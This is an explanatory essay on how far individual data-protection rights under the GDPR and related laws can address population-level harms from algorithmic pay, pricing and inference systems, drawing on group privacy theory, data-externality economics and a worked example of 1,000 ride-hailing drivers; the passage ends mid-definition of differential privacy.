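# Individual Data Rights and Population-Level Harm from AI Systems

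## Harm to a population and rights held by individuals

Individual data rights are a person's legal rights over the data an organisation keeps about them or the decisions it makes about them. In Europe, most of these rights come from the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), which lets people refuse consent to some uses of their data, ask for a copy of it, and challenge certain fully automated decisions. Many of the AI systems discussed here set pay, prices, rankings or access to services for thousands or millions of people at once. Some of the harm they do is population-level harm, which can be seen or measured only by comparing or adding up outcomes across many people. People have nonetheless tried to fight such harm with individual rights, most persistently in the disputes between Uber and its drivers. How far can rights that people exercise one at a time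 address this kind of harm?

### Tuning a system to a total

Engineers who build a system to set pay or assign work have to specify what counts as a good result. They usually choose an aggregate measure, such as total trips, total revenue or average waiting time. The system then searches for settings that improve that measure, and the effects on any one person are a by-product.

The ride-hailing company Lyft has published an unusually clear account of the method. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe how every few seconds the company gathers the waiting riders and free drivers into a batch, gives each possible pairing a score, and picks the set of pairings with the highest total. If $w_{ij}$ is the score for pairing rider $i$ with driver $j$, and $a_{ij}$ is 1 when the two go together and 0 when they do not, the task is to maximise

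$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,a_{ij}$$

with at most one driver per rider and one rider per driver. In their worked example, Driver A is three minutes from Rider 1 and ten from Rider 2, while Driver B is two minutes from Rider 1 and five from Rider 2. Rider 1 asks first. Sending the nearest car gives Rider 1 a two-minute wait and Rider 2 a ten-minute one, twelve in all. Swapping the cars gives three and five, which makes eight. Rider 1 waits a minute longer and Rider 2 saves five.

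Few people would call that minute a harm, and a regular customer will probably be Rider 2 on some other evening. In experiments across most of its markets, Lyft found gains for drivers, riders and the company, including more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. It becomes a problem if the same people are Rider 1 every time. The sum doesn't account for who loses the minutes, so a matching that concentrates them in one neighbourhood can score exactly the same as one that spreads them around.

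Testing often has the same gap. Companies commonly try out a change with an A/B test, in which one random set of users gets the new version and another keeps the old. *Fairness through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020), a paper from LinkedIn, points out that most testing platforms mainly report the average effect. In its example, a website has ten users who each visit once a day. A change that doubles total visits might double everyone's, or it might more than quadruple some people's and cut the rest, and a report of averages would show the same result for both.

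The problem can begin even earlier, during training. Developers usually train a speech recogniser, for example, to minimise its average error. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) explains that non-native speakers tend to get worse results because they make up a small share of that average. Some of them then stop using the product, their share of the data shrinks, and the next version may serve them even worse. Developers could instead use the method the paper proposes, which limits the worst error any sizeable group could suffer and does not require knowing who the groups are.

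### Three kinds of population-level harm

Population-level harms differ in how they can be detected, and unequal distribution between groups can be detected only by comparing the groups. Tisné's *The Data Delusion* describes online advertisements for housing, jobs and credit that discriminated by race and gender. A woman who never saw a job advertisement has no evidence of discrimination until somebody finds out what men saw.

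Other harms come from inference, when a system draws conclusions about one person from data about other people. *A relationship and not a thing* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2022) describes machine learning models as learning about a population in order to make predictions about an individual. The paper discusses Robert Williams, who sued over his false arrest by Detroit police and demanded changes to their use of facial recognition, which depends on patterns learned from other people's faces. His own case could not show whether the system made such mistakes more often with people like him, because that would take records of many arrests. Tisné goes further and argues that other people's data now affects people more than their own does. The mechanism is clear, but the claim is hard to establish in general.

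The remaining kind of harm consists of losses that are too small for any one person to bother about but large in total. According to *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018), heavy use of navigation apps that route drivers around traffic, such as Waze, can worsen congestion for all drivers. This harm need not affect one group more than another. Each driver loses only a few minutes, so the loss looks substantial only when someone adds up the minutes across a city.

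Kulynych and colleagues treat harms like this as negative externalities, the economists' term for costs that an activity imposes on others, and they give a way to write them down. Suppose a company chooses its system's settings, $\theta$, with two aims: its own gain, and its estimate of the benefit to society, $\hat{B}(\theta)$. Let $B(\theta)$ be the true benefit, counting everyone. If $\theta^*$ is the setting the company picks using its estimate, and $\theta^\circ$ the one it would have picked had it known the truth, the externality is

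$$\Delta B = B(\theta^*) - B(\theta^\circ)$$

and a negative value means harm. The gap can open without any ill will. A company that adds up benefits over its own users leaves out the people on the quiet street that its app has filled with cars. Better estimates would close that gap, but they would not help where the purpose of the system is itself harmful. Kulynych and colleagues mention surveillance by facial recognition that is equally accurate for every skin colour and still costs the whole population some of its privacy.

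One system can do harm in more than one of these ways. For example, an advertising system may infer a person's gender from the browsing of similar people and then withhold a job advertisement on that basis.

### A pay formula and 1,000 drivers

An imaginary platform has 1,000 drivers, 800 of whom work by day and 200 by night. The platform changes the formula that sets their pay.

| | Drivers | Change per driver, per week | Change for the whole group, per week |
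|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 800 | −£5 | −£4,000 |
| Night | 200 | +£20 | +£4,000 |
| All | 1,000 | £0 on average | £0 |

Average pay and the platform's wage bill stay the same, so a manager who watches either figure won't notice the change. A day driver may not notice it either, because her earnings vary by much more than £5 with the weather, her hours and her luck. But over a year she loses £260, and the day drivers together lose £208,000.

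Whether the change is unfair is a separate question. The platform may have been correcting low pay for night work, or many of the day drivers may have children at home and be unable to switch to nights. The numbers are consistent with both possibilities, and nobody can debate them without first knowing that pay shifted from day drivers to night drivers.

An ordinary measure of inequality would help less than one might expect. Saint-Jacques and colleagues recommend the Atkinson index, which economists use to compare the spread of incomes between countries. For amounts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it is

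$$A_\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^{\,1-\varepsilon}\right)^{1/(1-\varepsilon)}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i}$$

where $\varepsilon$, here any positive number other than 1, expresses how much the person using the index dislikes inequality. The index is zero when everyone has the same amount. Its value is the share of the total that this person would give up to have the rest divided equally.

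Suppose all 1,000 drivers earned £500 a week before the change. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, the new formula raises the index from zero to about 0.0001. A manager with that degree of dislike for inequality would give up roughly £50 of a £500,000 weekly wage bill to avoid it, which is close to indifference. Now suppose night drivers started on £400 and day drivers on £500. The change narrows the gap, so the index falls and the new formula counts as an improvement, even though the same 800 people still lose £5 each. To find them, someone has to think of comparing day drivers with night drivers.

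### Consent, access and automated decisions

The GDPR protects "personal data", which Article 4 defines as information relating to an identified or identifiable "natural person" (a living human being, as opposed to a company), called the "data subject". Consent, access and the protections against automated decisions belong to the data subject.

Consent means agreement to the use of one's data, and it has to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It is only one of six grounds on which Article 6 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* allows an organisation to use personal data. Others include the performance of a contract with the person and the organisation's "legitimate interests", unless the person's interests or rights outweigh them. A platform that needs trip records to work out a driver's pay might well rely on the contract and never ask for consent. Where an organisation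 does rely on consent, Article 7 requires it to be able to prove that the person agreed, and to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not make earlier uses of the data unlawful.

The right of access, in Article 15 of the *General Data Protection Regulation*, lets anyone send an organisation an access request, a formal demand for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The organisation must also state why it uses the data, who has received or will receive it, how long it expects to keep it, if it can say, and the source of any data that did not come from the person. The copy must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others. A day driver on the imaginary platform could expect to receive the records of her own trips and payments.

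Article 22 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person can also use an access request to find out whether such decision-making exists and to obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and likely consequences of the decision-making for them.

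All of this may soon change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 and expects to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that one amendment could let organisations resist access requests that serve a purpose other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. Another would make it easier to argue that a fully automated decision was necessary for a contract, even where a person could have made it. Member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the governments want to keep the present definition of personal data, and that final talks cannot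 start until the European Parliament has settled its own position.

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system of safeguards. The new system took effect on 5 February 2026. Under the amended *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), strict limits remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. An organisation may fully automate most other significant decisions if it informs the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

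In the United States, rights over data vary from state to state. A plaintiff also needs "standing" to sue, which in practice means showing a concrete personal injury. Metcalf and colleagues found in 2022 that courts often did not recognise harms from computation as injuries. Williams could demand changes to police practice because the police had arrested him. Belonging to a group that the system might treat worse would not have been enough.

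### Detecting and contesting

Two separate tests help in judging what any of these rights can do about a population-level harm. The first is whether someone can use the right to detect the harm, meaning to get evidence good enough to show that it exists and whom it affects. On the imaginary platform, someone would have to show that pay fell for daytime drivers and rose for night drivers, and that the formula, not a slow month, caused the change.

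The second is whether someone can use the right to contest the harm, by bringing a challenge before a body with the power to stop or repair it, such as the platform's management, a court or a regulator. This standard is higher than Article 22's, where "contest" refers to a decision about one person. If a human reviewer gives one day driver her £5 back, the other 799 still lose a total of £3,995 a week.

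Passing one test does not guarantee passing the other. A researcher with the pay records of all 1,000 drivers could detect the shift but have no right to bring a claim, while a driver could ask for a human review of her own pay and never learn that there was a pattern. In practice, the two depend on each other, because Metcalf and colleagues argue that people's chances of redress depend on access to documents about how a system works and what it does.

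Showing whom a harm falls on also means naming a group, and the 800 day drivers may not know they are one. They have not met or organised, and they are linked by a line in a pay formula. The theory of group privacy concerns whether people can be wronged as members of such a group.

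## Who is wronged when an algorithm forms the group

The term "group privacy" is older than the large-scale data analysis that now lets companies draw conclusions about whole groups. Edward Bloustein, an American legal scholar, used it in 1978 for people who knew they belonged together, such as a married couple or a lawyer and client, and called it a "right to huddle". He defined group privacy as "an attribute of individuals in association with another within a group" (quoted in Helm, 2016, *Group Privacy in Times of Big Data*). He did not think the group itself had this right.

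His version fits cases where someone breaks a confidence. If a lawyer repeats a client's secret at dinner, the client knows what she confided and who repeated it. The 800 day drivers on the imaginary platform have confided nothing to one another. They are an ad hoc group, a set of people grouped by an algorithm, usually without their knowledge. If the new pay formula wrongs anyone, the victim could be the group of 800, each driver in it, or a wider public with an interest in how companies use data. Each answer has defenders, and each would mean a different claimant in court.

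### No safety in numbers

*Group Privacy* (Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot, 2017) collects work by lawyers, philosophers and social scientists on groups of this newer kind. Taylor's chapter describes a project in the Dutch city of Eindhoven that used lights, colours and scents to change how people behaved on busy nightlife streets. The project did not need to identify anyone, and the group consisted of whoever was on those streets at the time.

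Data protection law mostly stops applying once an organisation has removed everything that could identify a person. Taylor argues that this leaves people exposed, because someone who wants to find an ethnic minority or a political network needs a location, not names. An organisation that uses anonymous data has no duty to tell the people whose data it holds, and they have almost no way to discover misuse. Taylor acknowledges that her three case studies, mostly from poorer countries, concern harms that might happen, so they show that a risk exists but not how often people have been harmed.

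The groups an algorithm forms can also be inaccurate. In poor communities, several people may share one phone, so a single profile combines data from all of them, while someone with bad reception may carry several SIM cards and appear to be several people. Taylor and colleagues point out that a lender could interpret the same traces as one successful trader or a group of borrowers, and a security service could interpret them as one curious person or a network of dissidents.

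The same techniques can do a lot of good. *Big Data as Tracking Technology and Problems of the Group* (Asgarinia, 2023) describes how researchers used anonymous call records to track people leaving the areas of Haiti struck by cholera in 2010, which helped predict where the disease would spread. Officials could use the same findings to restrict travel for everyone who had left those areas, sick or healthy.

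Asgarinia explains what is troubling about this with a distinction from the philosopher Anton Vedder. A distributive profile is true of every member of a group. A non-distributive profile is true only of the group as a whole, like the statement that 90 per cent of certain patients have a symptom, which does not reveal which patients have it. If the platform's analysts find that 600 of the 800 day drivers have children at home in the evening and cannot easily switch to nights, they might conclude that day drivers will accept less, and take £5 a week from all of them. The other 200 would then lose money because of a fact about somebody else. Asking the platform to correct its records would not help them, because they do work by day and the records may be accurate.

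### A right that belongs to the group

The boldest claim in *Group Privacy* comes from Floridi, a philosopher of information, who argues that a group can hold a right to privacy that none of its members holds. He first has to deal with the number of possible groups. Any $n$ people can form $2^n$ groups, counting the empty group and the groups of one. The platform's 1,000 drivers can form about $10^{301}$, too many for anyone to search for violated rights.

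Floridi argues that a purpose always comes before the group. A retailer wants to advertise to pregnant women in Oxford, so it chooses the features that identify them, and that choice creates the group. He compares this with a class action, a single court case for many people, over clothes dryers that allegedly could catch fire. The alleged defect determined the group, which was people who had bought certain dryers between 2002 and 2011. In the same way, a company that sorts people for its own purposes also determines who can complain about the sorting.

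The argument also requires that such a group can have rights at all. Floridi compares rights to the properties of a pile of library books. Each book has an author but the pile has none, and sceptics think rights are like authorship and belong only to individuals. The pile is flammable because the books are, and moderates think a group has a right only because its members do. The pile is heavy although no single book is, and Floridi thinks some rights are like weight, such as a nation's right to govern itself. His example involving privacy is a private funeral. The family and friends hold the right to it together, since it would be odd to say that each mourner has a separate right to a private funeral.

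The funeral example is persuasive, but the mourners know one another and chose to meet, so they are the kind of group Bloustein's book already covers. The same is true of the peers in a quantitative study of social networking sites by Wolf, Willaert and Pierson, which Helm cites as evidence that group privacy is more than a sum of individual interests. The study found that the signs of managing privacy as a group differ from those of managing it alone, but it looked at peers deciding what to share with one another, and ad hoc groups make no collective decisions.

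For groups that a computer has made, Floridi also relies on the premise that information is part of what a person or group is. He argues that a breach of privacy is therefore closer to kidnapping than to trespassing, and that the right to privacy protects against unknown, unwanted or unintended changes to one's identity. He rejects the theory that people own their information as they own a pizza, because a company can take a copy of information and leave the original.

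If the profile made the group, there was no earlier group whose identity the profile could have changed. Floridi observes that people often object more to being profiled in the first place than to how they are treated as members. That objection makes sense from a person who would rather have stayed out of the group, but it is hard to attribute to a group that would not exist without the profiling.

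A more limited position keeps Floridi's premise but gives an ad hoc group only a limited right to manage its identity once the group exists. The argument starts from the shared features that define the group. When one borrower defaults, a lender may raise its estimate of the risk for everyone with a similar profile, including people it has never dealt with. No borrower can claim that profile as hers alone, so any claim over it must be joint. The group cannot act on its own behalf, but neither can a small child, who still has rights. For the group to hold a right, it may be enough that others can treat it badly and that an overseer can make a reasonable guess at what its members would want, such as an accurate classification.

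How much this right would achieve depends on its strength. If it gave groups control over every analysis that classified them, most data analysis would have to stop. If it only obliged companies to educate people about profiling, little would change. A workable version would require companies to tell the group, or its representative, how they classify its members. The imaginary platform would have to disclose that pay now depends on the shift, and how much each shift gained or lost. This would let the day drivers detect the harm, but not contest it.

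Asgarinia doubts that the established theories of group rights can support any of this. One theory models groups on companies such as Gulf Oil, which remains the same company, with the same responsibility for its pollution, as employees come and go. Another, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, gives a joint right to people who produce a public good together, such as a cultured society. An ad hoc group lacks the unity of a company. It also has no joint project, because that would require its members to believe that what they do depends on what the others do, and they don't.

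She still wants to keep the group right, and defends it on practical grounds. Revealing health information about a group, for example, can damage its members' relations with other people. This is a good reason to prevent the release. But the members are the ones others would shun, so a right held by each of them might work just as well.

Asgarinia has a better argument in the case of patients who let researchers train a model on their data. The model yields conclusions about everyone with the same disease, including patients who took no part, and only the patients who took no part have a complaint. This is a data externality, an effect of one person's data on others, and it shows that individual consent cannot settle whether anyone is wronged. But each patient outside the study could object separately to what others now infer about her, so the case does not show that the group "all patients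 with the disease" is the victim.

### Rights of members and interests of the public

Anuj Puri's *A Theory of Group Privacy* (2021) divides the group right to privacy into three parts. The first protects a person's interest in the social identity she gets from taking part in groups. The second is her right to control information about herself and to resist algorithmic grouping. The third belongs to an organised group itself. An ad hoc group has no organisation, so its members have to rely on the right to resist algorithmic grouping, which each holds as an individual.

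If the day drivers formed a union, the union might have its own right to privacy, covering its strike plans, for example. That right would not directly affect their pay. A right against algorithmic grouping comes closer to addressing their complaint, but it would need limits. Any employer that pays extra for night work groups its staff by shift, and hardly anyone thinks this alone wrongs the day workers.

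Mantelero, an Italian law professor, looks for the victim outside the group. In his chapter of *Group Privacy* he proposes a right to "collective privacy" to limit the harm that invasive and discriminatory data processing can do to a group. One of his examples is a lender that scores borrowers by the small area where they live. Some residents may not care how the lender uses their data, and one with a bad record might even benefit from having financially careful neighbours. Mantelero argues that there is still a general interest in not stigmatising everyone in the area as a likely defaulter. He calls this interest non-aggregative because the residents want different things, so nobody could arrive at it by adding up their preferences. Like environmental protection, it rests on values that a society treats as fundamental, such as equality and freedom.

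Someone can represent an interest of this kind without being chosen by the group. Mantelero points to consumer law, under which associations and public authorities act for buyers who have never met. He would have data protection authorities supervise a risk assessment before a company uses a system. But his approach makes the particular group much less important, because he treats each cluster as a small part of a wider population with the same concerns. The day drivers would matter as workers or citizens rather than as a distinct group. Appealing to fundamental values would not settle their case either, since equality could count for or against the new formula.

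Salomé Viljoen, an American legal scholar, goes further and gives up individual control as the aim of the law. In *Socializing Data Value* (2021), she criticises both reformers who want to give people control over their data and those who want to get them paid for it. In her view, both overlook that companies produce data "to put people into population-based relations with one another". In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), her main statement of the theory, she calls these relations horizontal and the relation between a person and the company that collects her data vertical. Two day drivers who have never heard of each other have a horizontal relation if the platform uses one driver's shifts to predict the other's.

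On this theory, a data practice is wrong when it puts people into unjust and unequal relations, even if nobody learns a secret. A right to refuse can only keep data from flowing, but Viljoen wants the law to address how a society should govern through data as well as when it should leave people alone. Democratic institutions would decide which data to produce and for what purposes, and sometimes they would have good reason to produce more. The same trip records from the platform could help a city plan night buses or help the platform find out who will work for less, and no single driver's refusal would make much difference to either use.

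Democratic control has its own problems. On the imaginary platform, day drivers outnumber night drivers by four to one, so a vote among drivers would probably reverse the change even if night work had paid terribly before it. If the ratio were reversed, the day drivers would probably lose the vote as well as the money. If the whole city voted, few voters would know or care about the issue. Viljoen means democracy in an egalitarian sense, which a bare majority does not satisfy. Someone would still have to decide who counts as the public for a pay formula and how to protect the smaller shift.

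### Who could bring the case

A court needs a claimant, and here the distinction between a right of the group and a right of its members has practical effects.

| What the law would recognise | Who suffers the wrong | Who could act for the day drivers |
|---|---|---|
| A right of the group | The group of 800 | Someone with authority to represent the group |
| A right of its members | Each day driver | Any day driver, alone or with others |
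| A collective interest | The public, including the drivers | An association or a data protection authority |
| Democratic control of data | People in unjust data relations | A public body with power over the data |

Suppose the drivers won compensation for a year of the new formula. If the group held the right, the platform would owe the group £208,000, and somebody would have to decide whether to divide the money among the drivers or spend it on something like an independent audit of the platform's pay. The result would bind even drivers who had never heard of the case. If each driver held the right, the platform would owe each of them £260, and anyone could opt out. But few people will go to court over £260, so members who hold the right individually need a way to combine their claims. They also need pay records from both shifts to prove them.

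Existing privacy law focuses heavily on the individual. Taylor and colleagues report that the European Convention on Human Rights allows groups of people to complain, but the European Court of Human Rights does not let them do so as groups. By 2017 the court had allowed organisations to rely on the right to privacy in only about ten cases, compared with thousands of complaints from individuals. It has made a partial exception for mass surveillance, accepting claims from organisations acting in the general interest. Eijkman's chapter in the same book follows a case that Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and others brought against the British intelligence agencies. She finds it paradoxical that bulk interception sorts people into groups, yet the law lets them invoke only their individual rights.

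### Members who do not know, and groups that do not last

Critics of group rights can object that the members of an ad hoc group don't know it exists, and that it has no spokesperson or stable boundary. The members' ignorance is the least serious of these problems. A pickpocket wrongs his victim even if she doesn't notice, and Floridi makes the same point about a group that a company has silently profiled. People may have a claim that they cannot use because they don't know about it.

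Finding someone to speak for the group is harder. Hallinan and De Hert argue in *Group Privacy* that current law could treat people who unknowingly share a genetic feature only as it treats people who are legally incapable of acting for themselves. A genetic rights organisation might then have to act for them. Consumer groups already do similar work, so the idea is practical. But the group would not have chosen this organisation, which may misjudge what the group wants, and members could not dismiss it while they were unaware of it.

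The hardest problem is deciding who belongs to the group. Taylor and colleagues accept that one person may belong to more than a thousand groups at a time, and that a company can change both the members and the criteria in a split second, and they conclude that giving rights to all such groups would be an almost Sisyphean task. Class actions get around this by fixing a date. A court could define the day drivers as everyone who did most of their work by day in the month before the new formula. That is enough for compensation once somebody has found the harm, but it helps much less with a continuing right to manage the group's identity. A platform that sets pay separately for every trip might move the same driver between categories several times a day, and a group would be gone before anyone could speak for it. The objection therefore still applies to any right that an ad hoc group would have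 to exercise over time.

### Members who disagree

People in the same category can want opposite things. Taylor and colleagues imagine a news website that adapts itself to "male conservative sports fans". One reader is pleased and another is indifferent. A third is a woman whom the site has misclassified. The fourth fits the description exactly but doesn't want a personalised page, so nobody could speak for all four.

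The danger is greatest for members with little power. Pagallo warns in *Group Privacy* that a right held by the many can leave the vulnerable unheard. Feminist scholars have long made a similar argument about family privacy, which can hide violence at home. Authorities might also measure harm only across the population and then claim to have respected everyone's rights.

The editors reply that group privacy should add to individual privacy and never replace it. As a further safeguard, Puri's version leaves the right against algorithmic grouping with the individual, who can presumably choose not to use it. Neither reply removes the conflict. Perhaps 50 of the day drivers are about to move to nights and like the new formula. They can turn down their £260, but they cannot keep the formula if a court strikes it down for the other 750. The 200 night drivers would each lose £20 a week without having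 been part of the case. Any remedy that changes a shared formula will bind people who oppose it, whoever holds the right. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to a union agreement or a new law, and the best answer in each case is to give those who stand to lose a proper hearing.

### Whether discrimination law already covers it

Discrimination law routinely compares groups. In Europe and the United States, a claimant can often challenge a rule that looks neutral but puts people with a protected trait, such as sex or race, at a disadvantage. Asgarinia reports that Black or Latino people made up 92 per cent of those arrested in New York City for breaking Covid-19 rules. The figure does not prove discrimination, since it does not show who broke the rules, but a lawyer can tell what to investigate without a theory of group privacy.

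The day drivers share no protected trait. Suppose 340 of the platform's 1,000 drivers are women. The new formula's effect on women depends entirely on when they work.

| | Women by day | Women by night | Average change per woman, per week | Average change per man, per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same share of each shift | 272 | 68 | £0 | £0 |
| More women by day | 320 | 20 | −£3.53 | +£1.82 |

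If women make up the same share of both shifts, their losses and gains cancel out, as they would for any other group spread evenly between day and night. A comparison by sex, race or religion would then show no difference, even though 800 people lose £5 a week. If more women worked by day, they might have a claim unless the platform could justify the formula, but the 480 men on the day shift would lose just as much and have no such claim.

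Discrimination law therefore leaves a gap, but it isn't obvious that privacy should fill it. Asgarinia assumes that the group right to privacy is limited to a right against discrimination, and Mantelero's version also centres on discrimination. Legislators could get much of the same protection by adding to the list of protected traits, although no list could keep up with how quickly algorithms can produce new categories. Group privacy adds an objection to the sorting itself, even when it follows no trait that anyone has thought to protect.

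Angel and Calo (2024) argue that privacy scholars should explain why a problem such as discrimination or misinformation is worth studying as a privacy problem. For the day drivers, the answer depends on how the platform arrived at its pay formula. If the platform studied their family lives to learn how little they would accept, it used an inference about them to pay them less, and group privacy describes that wrong well. If it only varied pay by time of day, it inferred nothing about anyone, and the drivers would have an ordinary dispute about fair pay.

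## Consent and the data that other people give

A driver who doesn't want the imaginary platform to study her family life can refuse if it asks for her consent. That keeps her own answers out of its records, but the platform may still learn much the same thing from drivers who say yes.

The American retailer Target used data from women who had joined its baby shower registry to predict which of its other customers were pregnant. Analysts worked out how the registered women's shopping differed from other people's, then searched the remaining customer records for the same habits. A woman who had told Target nothing could get a high pregnancy score because of what she bought. *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum, Communications of the ACM, 2014) discusses the case and calls the result the "tyranny of the minority", because the few people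 who disclose something determine what can be inferred about everyone who resembles them.

Target never needed the consent of the woman with the high score. The registry members had chosen to disclose their pregnancies. The rule the analysts learned was about purchases in general and identified nobody. Target already had records of the woman's purchases because she shopped there. She could have paid cash, but she would have had no reason to unless she guessed that ordinary shopping might reveal a pregnancy. Even under the GDPR, which treats a prediction about an identifiable person as personal data, a company could often rely on a legal basis other than consent.

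One person's refusal also matters less as more people agree. Suppose the platform surveys its 800 day drivers and a random 100 of them answer, 75 of whom have children at home in the evening. The platform can estimate that about 75 per cent of all day drivers do, with a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points. If one driver withdraws her answer, the margin grows by less than a tenth of a point. Because the margin depends on the square root of the number of answers, nearly three-quarters of the 100 would have to withdraw before it doubled.

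This calculation assumes that the people who answer are typical, but they may not be. Customers who join a baby registry may plan ahead more than other pregnant women. A rule learned from unusual people will make more mistakes about everyone else, as speech recognisers do with non-native speakers. Refusing may then only cause the company to guess wrongly about the people who refused, and a driver can lose pay because of a wrong guess as easily as a right one.

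### How much other people reveal

In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017) gathered about 30.9 million public Twitter posts by 13,905 users. They focused on 927 people, each grouped with the 15 accounts they mentioned most, and estimated how often an ideal program could guess a person's next word from earlier posts. The estimate was about 53 per cent with the person's own posts, and just as high with posts by eight or nine of their contacts instead.

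Bagrow and colleagues then extrapolated to a much larger circle of contacts. The ideal program would reach 60.8 per cent accuracy from the contacts alone, and 64.0 per cent if it also had the person's own posts. If the person deleted their account, the platform could therefore still reach about 95 per cent of the maximum accuracy.

That 95 per cent is less intrusive than it sounds. It concerns predicting the next word in a post, often a common one such as "the", and it is an upper limit that no actual program had reached. When strangers replaced each person's contacts in the test, the limit was still 51.2 per cent. Strangers alone therefore supply 80 per cent of the achievable accuracy, because they write in the same language about the same news. Real contacts add about ten percentage points, and only that gain reveals anything about a particular person's social life.

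Even a stranger's data can be informative about a person. A review, *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), describes a test by Chen and colleagues with nearly 6,000 active Twitter users. The test compared how well users could be predicted from their friends' data and from the data of strangers who had been in the same places. Friends were better predictors overall, but a group of these strangers could sometimes do better than a small number of friends.

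Other researchers have predicted facts that people have more reason to hide. Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, tested how well members' data would have predicted sexual orientation and relationship status at each stage of a social network's growth. Predictions improved as the network grew and as more members shared their contact lists, and each effect strengthened the other. Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018), in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, found that Twitter users' data could help predict where non-users lived, especially non-users with many contacts on Twitter. Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, inferred a substantial share of the relationships between non-members from members' ties to one another and their email contacts with non-members.

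Garcia's point was that platforms could build such profiles, as Science News reported in *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*. This evidence does not prove that companies keep them. He deliberately used only the most basic public information, so a company with private messages and location records could probably do better.

Relatives have even less say, because they cannot choose whom they share DNA with. In 2018, police in California identified Joseph DeAngelo as the "Golden State Killer" by comparing DNA from a crime scene with profiles on a public genealogy website. They found his distant relatives and worked through their family trees. Few people will regret that result, but the same method would work on a protester or an anonymous sperm donor who had refused to take a DNA test.

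### Why personal data is cheap

If one person's data reveals another's, the price of data will be misleading. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, built an economic model of this data externality. A simplified version has two people, a woman and a man, and one trait that a platform wants to know about each, such as the lowest pay they would accept. Across the population, the trait has a variance of 1, which measures how uncertain the platform is about a person before it has any data. The two people's traits have a correlation, $\rho$, of 0.8.

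Suppose the woman reveals her trait exactly. The platform's best guess about the man is now 0.8 times her value, and its remaining uncertainty about him is

$$1 - \rho^2 = 1 - 0.64 = 0.36$$

Other people's data have removed 64 per cent of the uncertainty about him, even though he has disclosed nothing. His own data can remove at most the remaining 36 per cent. The same formula applies to families. Genetic scores that add up the effects of many genes have a correlation of about 0.5 between full siblings, so testing one sibling removes about a quarter of the uncertainty about the other's score.

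Now suppose that full knowledge of either person is worth £10 to the platform, while each of them values their privacy at £20. They would lose more than the platform would gain, so it is best if neither sells. But if the man expects the woman to sell, he expects to lose £12.80 of his privacy whatever he does. Selling his own data then costs him only another £7.20, so he will accept any offer above that. She can reason the same way about him.

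| | Value of the information to the platform | What the platform must pay | Platform's gain | The two people's combined gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sells | £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| One sells | £16.40 | £20.00 | −£3.60 | −£12.80 | −£16.40 |
| Both sell | £20.00 | £14.40 | £5.60 | −£25.60 | −£20.00 |

The platform makes a profit only if it buys from both people, so it offers each of them £7.20. Together they give up privacy worth £40 for £14.40. The price is too low because it covers only what a sale adds to the platform's knowledge of the seller. Each sale also damages the other person's privacy, which makes that person's data cheaper, and the seller doesn't have to pay for the damage.

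Buying data from two people here costs less than buying it from one. In Acemoglu and colleagues' full model, each person's data is a noisy signal of the trait, and this happens only when the correlation reaches about 0.85. They show more generally that the price a person receives never rises, and usually falls, as more people share.

The two people in the example sell their data even though they value their privacy at twice what the platform would pay for full knowledge of them. This weakens a common argument that people who give up their data for very little cannot care much about privacy.

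In the model, selling data increases the total benefit to users and the platform when people value their privacy at less than the information is worth to the platform. The market also works well if the data of those who care most about privacy is unrelated to anyone else's. It works less well when their data is correlated with that of people who care less. In one example, with two communities of ten people, a fairly weak correlation between the communities was enough for the market to do more harm than good. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem and can make it worse. A tax tailored to each person would solve it, but Acemoglu and colleagues consider that impractical. They suggest a mediator who would remove from each person's data whatever helps to predict other people.

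The model assumes that people know how closely their data is related to everyone else's, but hardly anyone does. It also treats the loss of privacy itself as the harm, whereas the day drivers lose money. Still, it explains why a platform could get every one of them to consent freely, at a price each thought acceptable, and leave them all worse off.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for protecting people in a dataset by limiting how much any one person's record can affect the results an analyst sees. According to the US standards agency NIST, large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used it successfully.

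*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) gives an example of the problem that differential privacy is meant to solve. Someone asks a medical database how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, then asks how many people not named X have it. Both answers are totals for a large group, but subtracting one from the other reveals whether X has the trait. Adding a little random noise to each answer prevents this.

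The formal definition, as Dwork (2011) states it in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, compares two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in at most one person's record. A randomised procedure $K$ gives $\varepsilon$-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

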